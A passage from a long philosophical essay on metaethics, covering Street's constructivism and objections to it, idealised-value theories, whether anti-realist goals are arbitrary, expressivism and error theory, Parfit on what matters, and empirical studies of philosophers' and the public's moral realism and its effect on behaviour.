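Street also fills in the details of other strange characters. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pains and pleasures as we do, except that he never cares about agony that will happen on a future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one way Street develops the story. If the man starts to care when Tuesday arrives, his earlier and later selves effectively have opposing aims, and the earlier ones plot to make Tuesday's self suffer. His behaviour then looks less like one person's mistake and more like a conflict between several people. The post replies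 that such a drastic change of preferences complicates the example, and proposes a different reading.

Filling in the details makes it easier to believe these characters are coherent, but many people will still think Caligula has missed something. Korsgaard agrees, because she thinks he is committed to valuing his victims' humanity. Another Kantian, Stephen Engstrom, grants that a coherent Caligula is conceivable but thinks general facts about moral sensibility and people's dependence on one another rule out his having reasons to torture people for fun. James Lenman, who like Street is inspired by Hume, thinks we should exclude torture for fun by deliberating together over time. His view explains why a community would condemn Caligula, but it explains less well why Caligula should care what the community decides.

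Street has since looked for a stronger answer. In work published in 2016, she suggests that ethics would be objective if every agent faced the same problem and ethics were the best or only solution to it. She identifies that problem as loss, since anyone who is attached to anything can lose it. Drawing on Buddhism, she proposes that people can escape this problem by identifying with awareness itself, which is no more one person's than another's, and that doing so leads to an ethics of compassion. This would give even Caligula a reason to change. However, he might prefer to risk disappointment, and critics doubt that people can adopt such an impersonal standpoint without becoming estranged from the things they love.

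### Greif's objections to Street

Greif makes five objections to Street's theory, and the most damaging concerns conflicting values. Suppose Joe wants a long, healthy life and also enjoys smoking. He should give up cigarettes if he reasons from his health, but give up on his health if he reasons from his enjoyment of smoking. Street says he should start from the values he holds most strongly, because they are more fully his own. But her rules are supposed to be ones nobody can break while still valuing things, and Joe can favour his weaker value and still value something. It is also unclear how to compare one strong value with several weaker ones, as when a woman's attraction to women conflicts with her religion, her fear of rejection and the morality she grew up with.

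This objection seems right, and it applies to the engineer if she values both the strangers' health and her country's honour. Street could say that when a person's values don't determine which of them matters more, there is no fact about what she should do, but then the people who most want guidance would often get none.

The second objection is about mistakes. Street says people can underestimate how much something matters to them. Greif imagines a smoker called Alex whose plans for his seventies give him decisive reason to stop smoking. Alex knows this, says "To hell with it!" and keeps smoking. Greif argues that Street cannot tell whether Alex has made a mistake or has simply changed his values. But this looks like a problem of evidence, because if Alex still cares as much about his plans, he is making a mistake even if no observer could be sure of it.

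Greif also argues that the theory is not new, because it amounts to relativism about individuals. Street would accept much of this, insisting only that the standards come from the person who has to act and not from whoever is judging him, so that two people who argue about Caligula's reasons are at least discussing the same thing. The theory could also be true even if it is unoriginal. A more serious problem for Street is that she treats reasons for belief in the same way. Whether a person ought to accept her theory would then depend on that person's standpoint, and Greif suggests that perhaps he should believe it and his readers should not.

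The fourth objection concerns regret. Suppose Alex used to belong to the Ku Klux Klan and is now ashamed of it. If he knew all the relevant facts at the time, and nothing else he valued counted decisively against racism, Street has to say that he had no conclusive reason to leave. On her view, he can hate what he did, but he can't correctly think he ought to have acted differently. Yet people who have changed deeply often believe they ought to have acted differently. Harman had the same difficulty with slave owners in a society that accepted slavery, but in Alex's case the two moral outlooks belong to one man.

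Finally, Greif objects that a reasoning error can change what a person should value. A person who reasons badly and abandons a value she should have kept has a new standpoint, and different things follow from it. This is not so strange, because a man who marries through bad judgement still acquires real obligations to his wife. But on Street's view, an error can also change the standards by which a person would recognise it as an error. If the engineer talked herself out of caring about strangers through muddled reasoning, and nothing else she valued supported caring about them, it would stop being true that she should care.

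### The self you would become

Other philosophers describe the result of such a procedure by imagining an improved version of the person. Railton did this with Lonnie-Plus. In 1989 David Lewis proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He said that to value a thing is to desire to desire it, which revives the definition of "good" that Moore had attacked. Lewis thought the ideal condition was the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. The engineer would have to imagine in detail what it is like to nurse a child through cholera and what it is like to stand in a crowd of proud citizens when the monument is unveiled.

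Michael Smith holds that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, which includes being well informed and having coherent desires. He hopes that all fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances, which would give everyone the same reasons. Lewis allowed that fully rational people might want different things even in the same circumstances.

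These views explain how people can be wrong about what they value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of Denny, who is about to buy a grand piano for $10,000. He knows the money could save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give it away. It seems natural to say that Denny's better-informed self knows best.

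It is harder to say which improvements count. A blow to the head could also change what Denny wants, but nobody thinks he should act on what he would want afterward. Carlsmith describes less obvious cases, such as a novel that turns most of its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her might regard it as brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had enlightened her.

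No human brain could hold full information, so it may not be as neutral a standard as it sounds. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny mirrored machines computing something he has no concept for. It says the result is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the being warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious that he can't, or it may just have become alien to him.

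He considers three ways to choose the right procedure. The first is to find one that is correct whatever the person thinks of it. But a subjectivist has trouble explaining why it should have authority over someone who rejects it, and even full information may leave a conflicted person with several ways to resolve her conflicts. The second is to use the procedure that the person already favours. But most people have no settled opinion about procedures that involve galaxy-sized brains, and it isn't obvious why their opinions about procedures should override everything else they care about. The third is to let the idealised self choose. This is circular, because we first need to know which idealised self to consult. Someone whom a novel converted to egoism, for example, will approve of having read it.

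Enoch asks why anyone should idealise at all. We trust a person with a good watch about the time because she is more likely to be right about a fact that doesn't depend on her. Subjectivists can't say this about an idealised self, since they think its attitudes make things valuable rather than detect value that was already there. They can reply that people want things as they really are. Someone who drinks petrol because she thinks it is gin hasn't got what she wanted. This reply justifies correcting factual mistakes, but it doesn't obviously justify making a person more dispassionate or coherent, or removing a desire because of its origin. Dorsey similarly argues that critics and defenders have both overlooked how much the roles of idealisation can differ.

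Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over a person unless she gives it that authority. She can be wrong about how to get what she already values, and she can decide to trust the verdicts of some imagined selves more than others, but she can't avoid deciding. This makes idealised values more like advice than the result of a fair bet. Suppose the engineer learns that a wiser version of herself would build the monument. She should listen if the wiser engineer would build it because she knows that the strangers already have clean wells. But she can reasonably refuse to become the wiser engineer if the reason is that years of ceremonies and speeches have made that engineer love her country more and the strangers less.

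## Whether goals are arbitrary if value depends on our attitudes

Suppose the engineer refuses to become the wiser engineer because she wants to keep caring about the strangers. A critic may say that her goal is arbitrary because, if there are no stance-independent values, she can appeal only to what she happens to care about, and she could have cared about something else. But "arbitrary" has at least four meanings, and the critic needs to say which one he means.

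### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

People sometimes call a choice arbitrary because it was made at random, as when a shopper takes one of two identical tins. The engineer did not choose at random between the pipes and the monument. Hardly anyone chooses their deepest concerns at all, and a person who cares about suffering can't stop caring by tossing a coin.

The engineer has reasons for her goal, which the critic may instead mean to deny. The wells carry cholera, cholera kills children, and pipes would prevent it. Anti-realists can accept these as reasons. On Street's view, they are reasons for the engineer because of everything else she values.

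Or he may mean that her goal could have been different. It could have been, since she might have preferred the monument if she had grown up in a family that revered national glory. But that is so whether or not realism is true, because people's concerns have causes either way. A man who would have married someone else if he had moved to another town needn't love his wife any less when he realises this. As Schwenkenbecher and Rubin (2019) explain in *Should Environmental Ethicists Fear Moral Anti-Realism?*, the expressivist Simon Blackburn adds that whether to take an obligation less seriously after learning where it came from is itself a question about what to value. The engineer can answer it by her own standards, which may give her reason to distrust an admiration for monuments that she got from the monument builders' schoolbooks, but are unlikely to give her reason to let children die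 because she might have had different parents.

Finally, a goal might be arbitrary because its justification runs out. Someone who wants to end cholera can say that it causes agony and death, but she may have nothing to add if asked why agony matters. Realists also run out of reasons at about this point. They can say that agony is bad whatever anyone thinks, but this describes the status of its badness without giving a further reason to relieve it. Any chain of reasons has to stop, go round in a circle or continue forever.

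The engineer's goal is not arbitrary in the first two senses, and it is arbitrary in the other two only in the way that everyone's goals are. The critic still has a point, because a nationalist whose reasons stop at his country's glory could be as coherent and well informed as the engineer. A realist can say that the nationalist's reasons stop in the wrong place. Whether an anti-realist can say so depends on the kind of anti-realism.

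### Simple subjectivism

In the simplest form of subjectivism, "this goal is good" means "I approve of this goal". Critics often write as if this were the only alternative to realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, no professional philosopher thinks morality is a matter of personal whim, like a favourite flavour of ice cream.

If calling a goal good only reports the speaker's approval of it, then an engineer who says pipes are better than a monument and a nationalist who says the opposite are both reporting their attitudes truly. They contradict each other no more than two people do when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not", yet they obviously disagree. If the engineer used to admire monuments, she can't say that she was mistaken, because her old statement was true when she made it. She can keep her goal for as long as she approves of it, but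 she can't approve of it *because* it is good, since its goodness is just her approval.

Views that appeal to a person's idealised attitudes leave more room for error, but two people may have different idealised attitudes. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed using the same ideal observer for everyone, one who knows everything and is impartial. The engineer and the nationalist could then disagree about what this observer would approve of. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why either of them should care what the observer approves of. Drunken Vikings would also react to the monument, and calling the observer's reaction "moral" doesn't explain why it matters more than theirs.

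### Cruelty that everyone approves of

Expressivists think simple subjectivists go wrong by treating moral statements as reports of the speaker's attitudes. The expressivist Allan Gibbard holds that a person who judges an act wrong accepts norms that forbid it. Roughly, this means she intends to follow those norms, encourages others to follow them, and tends to feel anger or guilt when somebody breaks them. The engineer and the nationalist disagree because they accept conflicting norms about how to spend the same money.

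Blackburn argues that an expressivist can say cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. On his view, the sentence "If we all approved of cruelty, it would be fine" is itself a moral statement, and anyone who sincerely makes it accepts a norm that permits cruelty wherever people approve of it. Hardly anyone accepts that norm. When we imagine a society that enjoys cruelty, we judge it by the attitudes we have now, which respond to the victims' pain and not to the spectators' approval. An expressivist can therefore also call the nationalist mistaken.

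The engineer may still feel uneasy, because a nationalist who accepts expressivism can say just as sincerely that glory would matter even if nobody cared about it. Expressivism gives no reason to side with either of them. Blackburn could reply that a theory of moral language isn't meant to settle their dispute, and that the engineer should argue with the nationalist about dying children rather than metaethics. That seems right, but it won't satisfy someone who wants a guarantee that her values are correct.

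Expressivists who go this far may also call it a *fact* that cruelty is wrong, which makes them hard to distinguish from realists. Gibbard answers that the two differ in where their explanations start. Realists start with moral facts and explain moral judgements as attempts to describe them, while expressivists start with what it is to make a moral judgement and use that to explain talk of moral facts.

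The best-known objection to expressivism is the Frege-Geach problem, named after the philosophers Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. Consider this argument:

1. Letting the strangers die is wrong.
2. If letting the strangers die is wrong, then building the monument is wrong.
3. So building the monument is wrong.

The conclusion follows. But someone can accept 2 without disapproving of letting the strangers die. If "wrong" expresses disapproval in 1, it seems to do something else in 2, and an argument fails if a key word changes its meaning partway. Blackburn once suggested that 2 expresses disapproval of a *combination* of attitudes, namely disapproving of letting the strangers die but not of building the monument. Anyone who accepted 1 and 2 but rejected 3 would then have a combination of attitudes that they disapprove of. Critics reply that having such a combination would be a moral failing,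 whereas the person has made a mistake in logic. Expressivists have since offered more elaborate solutions, but none has won general agreement. If they all fail, expressivism is wrong about moral language, but that would not show that anyone's goals are arbitrary.

### What to do with a mistaken morality

Error theorists such as Mackie think moral statements are never true, including statements that an act is morally permissible. Their theory therefore doesn't imply that everything is morally permissible. An error theorist who denies that letting strangers die is wrong also denies that it is permissible.

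Many error theorists reject only moral facts and accept that people can have other reasons, such as those based on what they want. They disagree about what to do with moral talk, which abolitionists would give up. An engineer who followed the abolitionists could still want the strangers' children to live, build the pipes and look for others who want the same, but she would have to stop saying that her society *ought* to pay for them.

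Richard Joyce would keep morality as a useful fiction. He thinks people could go on using moral language while admitting, when they think critically, that none of it is true, just as they can become absorbed in a novel without believing it. The fiction could strengthen their resolve, in the way that someone who tells himself he *must* do fifty sit-ups is less likely to stop at thirty, even if he knows nothing special happens at fifty.

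Another option is to keep evaluative language but use it differently. Kahane, in *If Nothing Matters*, discusses Sebastian Köhler and Michael Ridge's proposal that people who stopped believing in evaluative facts could adopt the kind of language that expressivists describe, because they would still want language that guides their decisions and emotions. Jonas Olson suggests, more conservatively, that people keep their moral beliefs in daily life and remember the error theory only in reflective moments. Kahane doubts that this is stable, since a person who learns that there are no witches doesn't go on believing that a neighbour is one. An error theorist who sees hooligans set fire to a cat and can't help judging it wrong has presumably stopped believing the error theory for that moment.

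If the engineer already cares about the strangers, she would lose little through abolition, at least in private. The fiction would be more useful to people whose concern weakens when helping requires more sacrifice. But all this advice assumes that some things, such as cooperation or getting what one wants, are worth having. Kahane points out that someone who thinks *nothing* has value can't recommend either keeping morality because it is useful or giving it up.

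### "Nothing would matter"

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare had a young Swiss guest who read Albert Camus, decided that nothing mattered, and fell into despair. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is used to do. They agreed that it expresses concern, and that concern is always somebody's. The guest admitted that he was concerned about many things, and he ate a hearty breakfast the next morning.

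Parfit (2006) thought Hare had missed the point, because there is a use of "matters" that Hare did not understand. Hare never reminded his guest that some things, such as suffering, *do* matter. Parfit later claimed that without irreducible truths about reasons, nothing would matter at all. His argument is roughly this:

1. Something matters, in the important sense, only if people have reasons to care about it that don't depend on their attitudes.
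2. There are such reasons only if there are irreducible truths about what people have reason to do or want.
3. So if there are no such truths, nothing matters.

Parfit was convinced that there are such truths, so he was not a nihilist. In *On What Matters* he called both naturalism and non-cognitivism, the family of views that includes expressivism, "close to Nihilism". He said that if either were true, he and two philosophers he admired, Henry Sidgwick and W. D. Ross, would have wasted much of their lives.

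Naturalists reject premise 2, because they think natural facts can be reasons enough. Anti-realists reject premise 1, often by saying that mattering *to* someone is a kind of mattering. Daily Philosophy's *Nothing Matters. Or Does It?* leans towards Hare, on the grounds that it's hard to see how things could matter except by mattering to someone. But Parfit wanted to know what *deserves* concern, and facts about what people care about don't answer that, since the strangers' lives matter to the strangers but a miser's coins also matter to the miser.

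Schroeder gives a better reply in *What Matters about Meta-ethics?* He argues that Parfit did not waste his life, because Parfit wrote *Reasons and Persons*, one of the last century's most important contributions to thinking about how to live, and such progress is among the things that matter most. This argument doesn't mention irreducible truths. Schroeder thinks that what mattering *is* can ultimately be explained in purely non-evaluative terms, but he is surer that some things matter than he is of any such explanation, and would give up the explanation if the two conflicted. The engineer can argue the same way. Her pipes keep children alive, and children's lives matter, so she isn't wasting her career. A metaethical theory threatens this conclusion only if it implies that one of her premises is false. Schroeder concedes that some theories threaten his argument, including the crudest forms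 of expressivism and an error theory about all value. Parfit would add his opponents' theories, but he has to show that they imply that nothing matters, and premise 1 just assumes that they do.

Even if Parfit's conclusion were true, Hare's guest would have had no reason to despair. If nothing is good or bad, Kahane observes, then it isn't bad that nothing matters. Believing that nothing matters could still change people, because they usually stop caring about things they come to see as worthless. Someone who decides that bird-watching is pointless, for example, will probably give it up. Kahane predicts that a person who sincerely thought everything worthless would lose most of her long-term projects and keep little more than hunger, aversion to pain and similar drives. His prediction assumes that concern usually depends on beliefs about value. Parents' love for a child may be an exception,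 since it doesn't seem to depend on believing that the child is valuable.

### Why realism seems necessary

Many people share Parfit's feeling that morality loses its importance without objective truths. Zhao (2020), in *Meaning, Moral Realism, and the Importance of Morality*, suggests that they are missing something modern realism doesn't offer either. For most of history, he says, people accepted *teleological* realism, the view that human life has a purpose set by God or by an important feature of the universe. Christians thought God made people for his glory, Stoics thought people should live in accordance with the reason that governs the cosmos, and Confucians thought Heaven required people to fulfil their social roles. Acting morally therefore connected people to something that deserved awe, which gave their lives meaning. Anyone who wanted a meaningful life had a reason to do whatever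 morality required, simply because morality required it.

Non-naturalists such as Enoch keep the objective requirements but drop God and the cosmic plan. Zhao compares them to theologians who describe God only by what he is not, because they say that moral facts are not natural and are unlike anything else. He argues that this description gives people no reason to feel awe, and concludes that non-naturalism does no more than anti-realism to give morality this kind of importance.

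This is a conjecture about the history of a feeling, and Zhao offers no survey or experiment to support it. It also requires God or the universe to *merit* awe, and he leaves open what meriting awe consists in. Parfit could say that it would have to be an irreducible truth about reasons. But the diagnosis explains why a person might learn that non-natural moral facts exist and feel no better. It also suggests that the engineer, who was building the pipes for the children, has less to lose than she fears. Zhao accepts that anti-realists can find meaning in helping others. They lose only the reason to do what is right *as such*, whatever it turns out to be.

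### Whether realism puts wrongness in the wrong place

Erdur, in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, goes further and argues that looking for an ultimate source of morality is a moral mistake. The argument can go like this:

1. If anti-realism is true, genocide is wrong ultimately because we judge it to be wrong.
2. If realism is true, genocide is wrong ultimately because an independent reality dictates that it is.
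3. In fact genocide is wrong because of the pain, suffering and loss that it involves.
4. So both views are mistaken.

Critics of anti-realism often ask whether genocide would be right if most people approved of it. Erdur similarly asks realists whether genocide would be acceptable if it caused all the same suffering but no independent reality made it wrong. Realists may answer that moral truths are necessary, so the question describes an impossible situation. Erdur replies that the question is about what is morally relevant. It is also necessary that two plus two is four, but anyone who said that genocide is wrong *because* two plus two is four would have misunderstood what is wrong with it.

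Realists should reject premise 2. A tower is tall because it has forty storeys, and a theory of what tallness is doesn't offer a rival explanation. Similarly, a realist can say that suffering makes genocide wrong, and would do so whatever anyone thought. This is especially easy for hedonist realists, who identify the badness of pain with how it feels and so don't need a separate reality to make it bad. Erdur doubts that a claim about the nature of wrongness could imply nothing about why things are wrong, but concedes that this doubt falls short of a proof.

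Expressivists can also avoid Erdur's objection. Blackburn, an expressivist, agrees with Erdur's moral point when he says that cruelty is wrong because of the pain it causes and not because of our attitudes.

Erdur's argument works better against Parfit's claim that nothing would matter. That claim implies that if philosophers discovered that there are no irreducible truths about reasons, a child's agony would not matter, though it would hurt as much as before. Most people would find this harder to believe than premise 1 of Erdur's argument.

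### Does a wilderness need moral realism?

Environmental ethicists commonly hold that people should value nature for its own sake, not only for its usefulness to humans. Some of them think this requires realism. They argue that if value comes from valuers, a wilderness nobody cared about would be worthless, and Routley's last man would do nothing wrong by destroying it. Darren Domsky adds that anti-realists will find environmental duties easier to ignore, because they know that arbitrary social and biological forces shaped their values. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin answer him with Blackburn's point about contingent origins, but they accept that how people react is an empirical question.

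They also distinguish three things people mean by saying that nature has "intrinsic" value. One is that nature is valuable for its own sake and not as a means. Anti-realists can easily say this, because people can value a forest for its own sake just as they can a record collection.

The second meaning, from Moore, is that a thing's value depends only on its internal properties. Anti-realists can accept this too, but environmentalists may not want to. A perfect copy of a Van Gogh has the same internal properties as the original, yet many people value the original more because of who painted it. Similarly, environmentalists may value an ancient forest partly for its history, because humans have never interfered with it.

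The third meaning is that nature's value doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Expressivists can follow Blackburn and agree, by accepting a norm that requires people to protect the forest whether or not anyone values it. Constructivists can partly agree. If the engineer would accept such a norm after full reflection, her claim that destroying the forest would be wrong even if nobody cared is true. But constructivists have to concede that it is true because of the norms she would accept, so a developer who would accept different norms after reflection need not be mistaken.

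Schwenkenbecher and Rubin think environmentalists can accept this, because the first kind of value is enough to support a duty to protect nature directly. That is true for people who already value nature, but the environmentalist can no longer claim that the developer is wrong by a standard that binds him too. Realism would supply such a standard, though not necessarily the one she wants. A realist who is also a hedonist thinks that a forest without sentient life has no value of its own. An expressivist who loves forests, on the other hand, can still condemn the last man. Whether the forest is worth protecting for its own sake therefore depends less on whether realism is true than on which things are valuable.

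Schwenkenbecher and Rubin also argue that anti-realism may make agreement easier. Many anti-realists think the purpose of moral discussion is to help people cooperate, so they have a reason, which realists lack, to seek consensus. A realist who is sure of her view may see no reason to change it just because others disagree. A realist could answer that disagreement shows somebody is mistaken, which is a good reason to keep investigating. Consensus is also a doubtful aim for anyone who wants to protect nature for its own sake. Forests can't take part in the discussion, and loggers and hikers might well agree to protect the woods near the road and cut down the ones nobody visits.

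## What philosophers and the public believe, and whether it changes behaviour

Darren Domsky predicts that anti-realists will find their duties easier to ignore. Psychologists have run experiments on similar claims about behaviour. They have also studied whether ordinary people think morality is objective. Many realists assume that people do, and argue that this supports realism.

### Philosophers

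For the latest PhilPapers Survey, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), Bourget and Chalmers asked 7,685 academic philosophers which views they accept or lean towards. In late 2020, 1,785 of them (23%) completed the survey. On metaethics, 62.1% favoured moral realism, 26.1% favoured anti-realism and the rest gave some other answer.

About 1,000 of them also answered a more detailed question and could choose more than one view. Naturalist realism got 31.6%, non-naturalism 26.6%, constructivism 20.8%, expressivism 10.6% and error theory 5.3%. Relativism and subjectivism were not among the options. The two kinds of realism add up to 58.2%, slightly less than the 62% for realism as a whole, perhaps because some constructivists call themselves realists.

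Only 18.9% of the philosophers were theists, so most of the moral realists believed in objective morality without believing in God. Opinion was more evenly divided on the meaning of life, which 33.0% thought subjective, 32.1% objective and 16.1% nonexistent. Many philosophers must therefore think that morality is objective but the meaning of life isn't, which fits Zhao's suggestion that modern realists have dropped the idea of a purpose built into the universe. On wellbeing, 53.2% favoured an "objective list" of things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, while only 12.7% favoured hedonism or a similar view.

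These numbers show which views philosophers take seriously. Bourget and Chalmers don't offer them as a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on it. A majority would be better evidence if its members had reached their view independently, but most of these philosophers work in the same analytic tradition and have presumably read many of the same books. Deferring to specialists may not help either. Among philosophers of religion, 78% were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers, probably in part because believers are more inclined to take up the subject.

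Philosophers who answered the survey may differ from those who didn't, although correcting for gender and specialisation lowers the realist share by only about two percentage points. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Asked whether moral judgements are the kind of thing that can be true or false, 80% of philosophers said yes when the question came before one about the origin of concepts, and 61% when it came after. Bourget and Chalmers had not predicted this difference and say it could be a fluke.

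Support for realism rose slightly between the first survey in 2009 and the second, eleven years later. In comparable departments it rose from 56.4% to 59.9%, though this may be only because different people responded. Among philosophers who answered both surveys, it rose from 54.9% to 56.4%, so few of them seem to have changed their minds.

### Asking the public

Psychologists have usually studied the public's views by asking about disagreements. In a 2004 study, Wainryb and her colleagues told children aged five to nine that Sarah thinks it's okay to hit and kick other children and that Sophie thinks it's wrong. They asked whether only one belief was right or both were, and counted "only one" as a realist answer and "both" as an anti-realist one. In 2008 Goodwin and Darley asked adults whether various moral statements were true, false, or "an opinion or attitude", and counted the first two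 answers as realist. Studies like these generally found that people are realists about some issues and not others. In Goodwin and Darley's study, 83% gave realist answers about robbery but only 17% did about euthanasia.

Pölzler and Wright (2019) argue in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* that both methods count too many people as realists. If Sarah and Sophie live in the same society, a relativist, like a realist, will say that only one of them is right, because their society's standards settle the matter. A subjectivist can call a moral statement true and mean true given her own attitudes. Error theorists and expressivists often had no suitable answer to choose.

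Pölzler and Wright recruited 98 people from Amazon's online marketplace for paid tasks and 74 from an American college. They taught the participants the difference between making a moral judgement and making a claim about the nature of morality, and tested whether they had understood it. They excluded 55 people for reasons such as rushing or copying explanations from Wikipedia, which left 117.

Their version of the disagreement task has up to three stages. Participants first consider two people from the same culture who disagree about a moral question. Those who say only one is right then consider two people from different cultures, each agreeing with his own culture. Those who still say only one is right consider two people to whom God has given different commands. Only participants who give the same answer all three times count as secular realists.

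In two other tasks, participants chose the best description of moral facts and said what morality most resembles. The table shows the results.

| Position | Chose it as the best description of moral facts | Chose the matching comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Secular realism | 20% | 10% (science or mathematics) |
| Realism based on God's will | 12% | 11% (religion) |
| Cultural relativism | 27% | 46% (social conventions) |
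| Individual subjectivism | 7% | 28% (personal taste) |
| Expressivism | 30% | 3% (exclamations such as "Yeah!") |
| Error theory | 4% | 3% (superstition) |

In total, 77% of answers about morality in general were anti-realist, as were 89% of answers about particular issues such as abortion and the death penalty. Half of the participants were consistently anti-realist and none was consistently realist. When Pölzler and Wright rescored the disagreements about particular issues the way earlier studies had, the share of realist answers rose from 11% to 40%. Much of the realism that earlier studies found may therefore have been relativism.

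The result may still exaggerate how anti-realist people are. Four of the six options were anti-realist, so someone choosing at random would pick one about 67% of the time, and 68% of participants picked one when they described moral facts. They weren't choosing at random, since some anti-realist options were much more popular than others. But the same people gave very different answers to the two questions in the table. Nearly a third chose expressivism when they read a description of it, but hardly any did when asked to compare morality to exclamations. They probably didn't have a settled view that both questions measured.

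### Whether people understand the question

In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, Bush and Moss (2020) argue that most participants in such studies are not answering the question researchers mean to ask. Goodwin and Darley had asked people why someone might disagree with them about a moral statement, and judged that only 7 of 102 explanations showed a misunderstanding. Bush and Moss recoded 100 of these explanations and found that only 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes, while 44% attributed it to something else. One participant, for example, suggested that a person who didn't think robbing a bank was wrong might be imagining extreme circumstances.

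People also give "relativist" answers about plain facts. In one study, 45% of Americans said that two people who disagreed about whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday could both be correct, but only 8% said the same about whether New York is further north than Los Angeles. Those who gave this answer about Caesar probably meant that either person might be right, since nobody knows. Hardly any of them can have meant that Caesar drank wine relative to one standard and abstained relative to another. This way of reading the question could also explain why people give more objectivist answers about moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees.

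Asking people directly whether morality is objective doesn't reliably show what they believe, because they may not understand "objective" in the intended sense. Bush and Moss asked 57 Americans what it means to say that moral truth is objective. After the two discussed the answers, one researcher thought that three people had given the intended meaning, and the other thought that nobody had. About 40% gave something close to the opposite meaning, such as that everyone has different views of what is moral. Others took "objective" to mean unbiased, which is a legitimate use of the word.

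Pölzler and Wright tried to prevent such misunderstandings by teaching and testing their participants. Bush and Moss reply that this measures what people think after a little training in philosophy, which may differ from what they thought before. They also doubt that a short survey can teach distinctions that students often miss after weeks of classes.

### The argument from how morality seems

Many realists, including Enoch and Huemer, use a version of this argument:

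1. To ordinary people, morality seems to consist of truths that hold whatever anyone thinks.
2. If something seems to be so, we have some reason to believe that it is.
3. So we have some reason to believe that moral realism is true.

Premise 2 allows that appearances can mislead, so the argument is meant only to put the burden of proof on anti-realists. Pölzler and Wright say that even most anti-realists, including Mackie and Blackburn, have accepted that burden. Pölzler and Wright think their results undermine premise 1, and that if how things seem creates any presumption, it favours anti-realism.

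The realist David Brink anticipated this sort of challenge. He said he was describing what people presuppose when they think and argue about morality, not predicting the results of a Gallup poll. People who have never heard of realism may still treat moral questions as having answers they could get wrong. When the engineer and the nationalist argue about the monument, for example, each tries to show that the other is mistaken.

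Pölzler and Wright answer that realists have offered little evidence about these presuppositions beyond a few disputed thought experiments. Their complaint is fair, but a bigger problem with Brink's reply is that it doesn't favour realism over expressivism if Blackburn is right that expressivists can also make sense of ordinary moral argument.

Bush and Moss's findings weaken the argument in a different way. If most people have never formed a view about whether moral truths depend on attitudes, then morality seems to them neither stance-independent nor stance-dependent. Realists would lose the presumption in their favour, and it wouldn't pass to anti-realists. Someone to whom morality does seem objective could still apply premise 2 to her own case, though she'd have to consider the evolutionary and social explanations of why it seems that way.

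### What people hear when someone calls morality objective

In *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2025), David Moss, Lance Bush, Montealegre and colleagues suggest that people call morality objective or relative partly to show whether they will tolerate disagreement.

In one study, 210 Americans read a survey answer by a man called John. Half read an objectivist answer, which said that when people disagree about a moral issue, at most one answer can be correct. The others read a relativist answer, which said that each person can be correct by his own moral standards. Participants who read the relativist answer rated John as more tolerant and empathic, as having better moral character, and as a more desirable colleague, neighbour or friend. The clearest difference was in tolerance. In a second study, 200 people rated both an objectivist and a relativist. They also preferred the relativist, but thought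 the objectivist took morality more seriously.

These preferences depend on whether the other person shares one's moral views. In a third study, 440 people gave 7,040 ratings of objectivists and relativists who agreed or disagreed with them about particular issues. Participants thought relativists had better moral character than objectivists among people who disagreed with them, but thought the reverse among people who agreed. The preference for objectivists was strongest when the other person shared the participant's view of incest, racial discrimination or shooting into a crowd. People may want their opponents to be flexible and their allies to be firm, which would explain this pattern.

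Relativism doesn't imply tolerance, as Harman pointed out, but people evidently expect the two to go together. Some may therefore call morality relative to avoid seeming intolerant, without having any view about stance-independence. The evidence for this is mixed. Participants changed their answers when Moss and colleagues asked them to respond in the way they thought would impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them. But telling participants only that such a person would evaluate them had no detectable effect.

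### Giving to charity

Young and Durwin (2012), in *Moral realism as moral motivation*, tested whether thinking about realism makes people more generous. Durwin stood near subway stations in Boston and asked 138 passers-by to give to a charity for poor children. Before describing the charity, he asked 46 of them whether they agreed that "some things are just morally right or wrong", wherever a person comes from. He asked another 45 whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that no moral question has an absolutely right answer. The remaining 47 heard neither question. Those asked the realist question were twice as likely to donate as those in either of the other groups.

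In a second experiment, 191 people online said how much of $20 they would give to a charity of their choice, though nobody had to pay. They offered an average of $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after an anti-realist one and $6.17 after a question about online studies. The realist group's average was higher because more of them offered the full $20. They weren't more likely to offer something, since about 80% did, compared with 90% of the other two groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

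These results don't support Domsky's prediction. People who had just agreed that morality depends on culture and upbringing were about as generous as people who had not been asked about morality.

The experiments also probably did not change anyone's metaethical beliefs. Nearly everyone said yes to whichever question they heard, and a single yes-or-no question is unlikely to convert anybody. The realist question was whether some things are right or wrong for people everywhere, and many constructivists and expressivists would say yes to that. The question may have just reminded people that some things are wrong.

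### Cheating

Rai and Holyoak (2013), in *Exposure to Moral Relativism Compromises Moral Behavior*, found that exposure to relativism made people behave worse. In their first experiment, one group read a relativist case for tolerating female genital mutilation, another read an absolutist case against it, and a third served as a control. People who had read the relativist case cheated more often in a raffle than people in either of the other groups. In the second experiment, participants who read a relativist definition of morality were more willing to commit petty theft than those who read an absolutist one.

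The first experiment doesn't isolate relativism, because the two arguments also reached opposite conclusions about a harmful practice. Reading that people should put up with serious harm might make cheating in a raffle seem trivial, whatever the reason given. A better test would compare a relativist who condemns the practice by her own standards with an absolutist who condemns it by universal standards. The second experiment avoids this problem, but it measured how willing people said they were to steal, not whether they stole anything.

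### How much weight the experiments can bear

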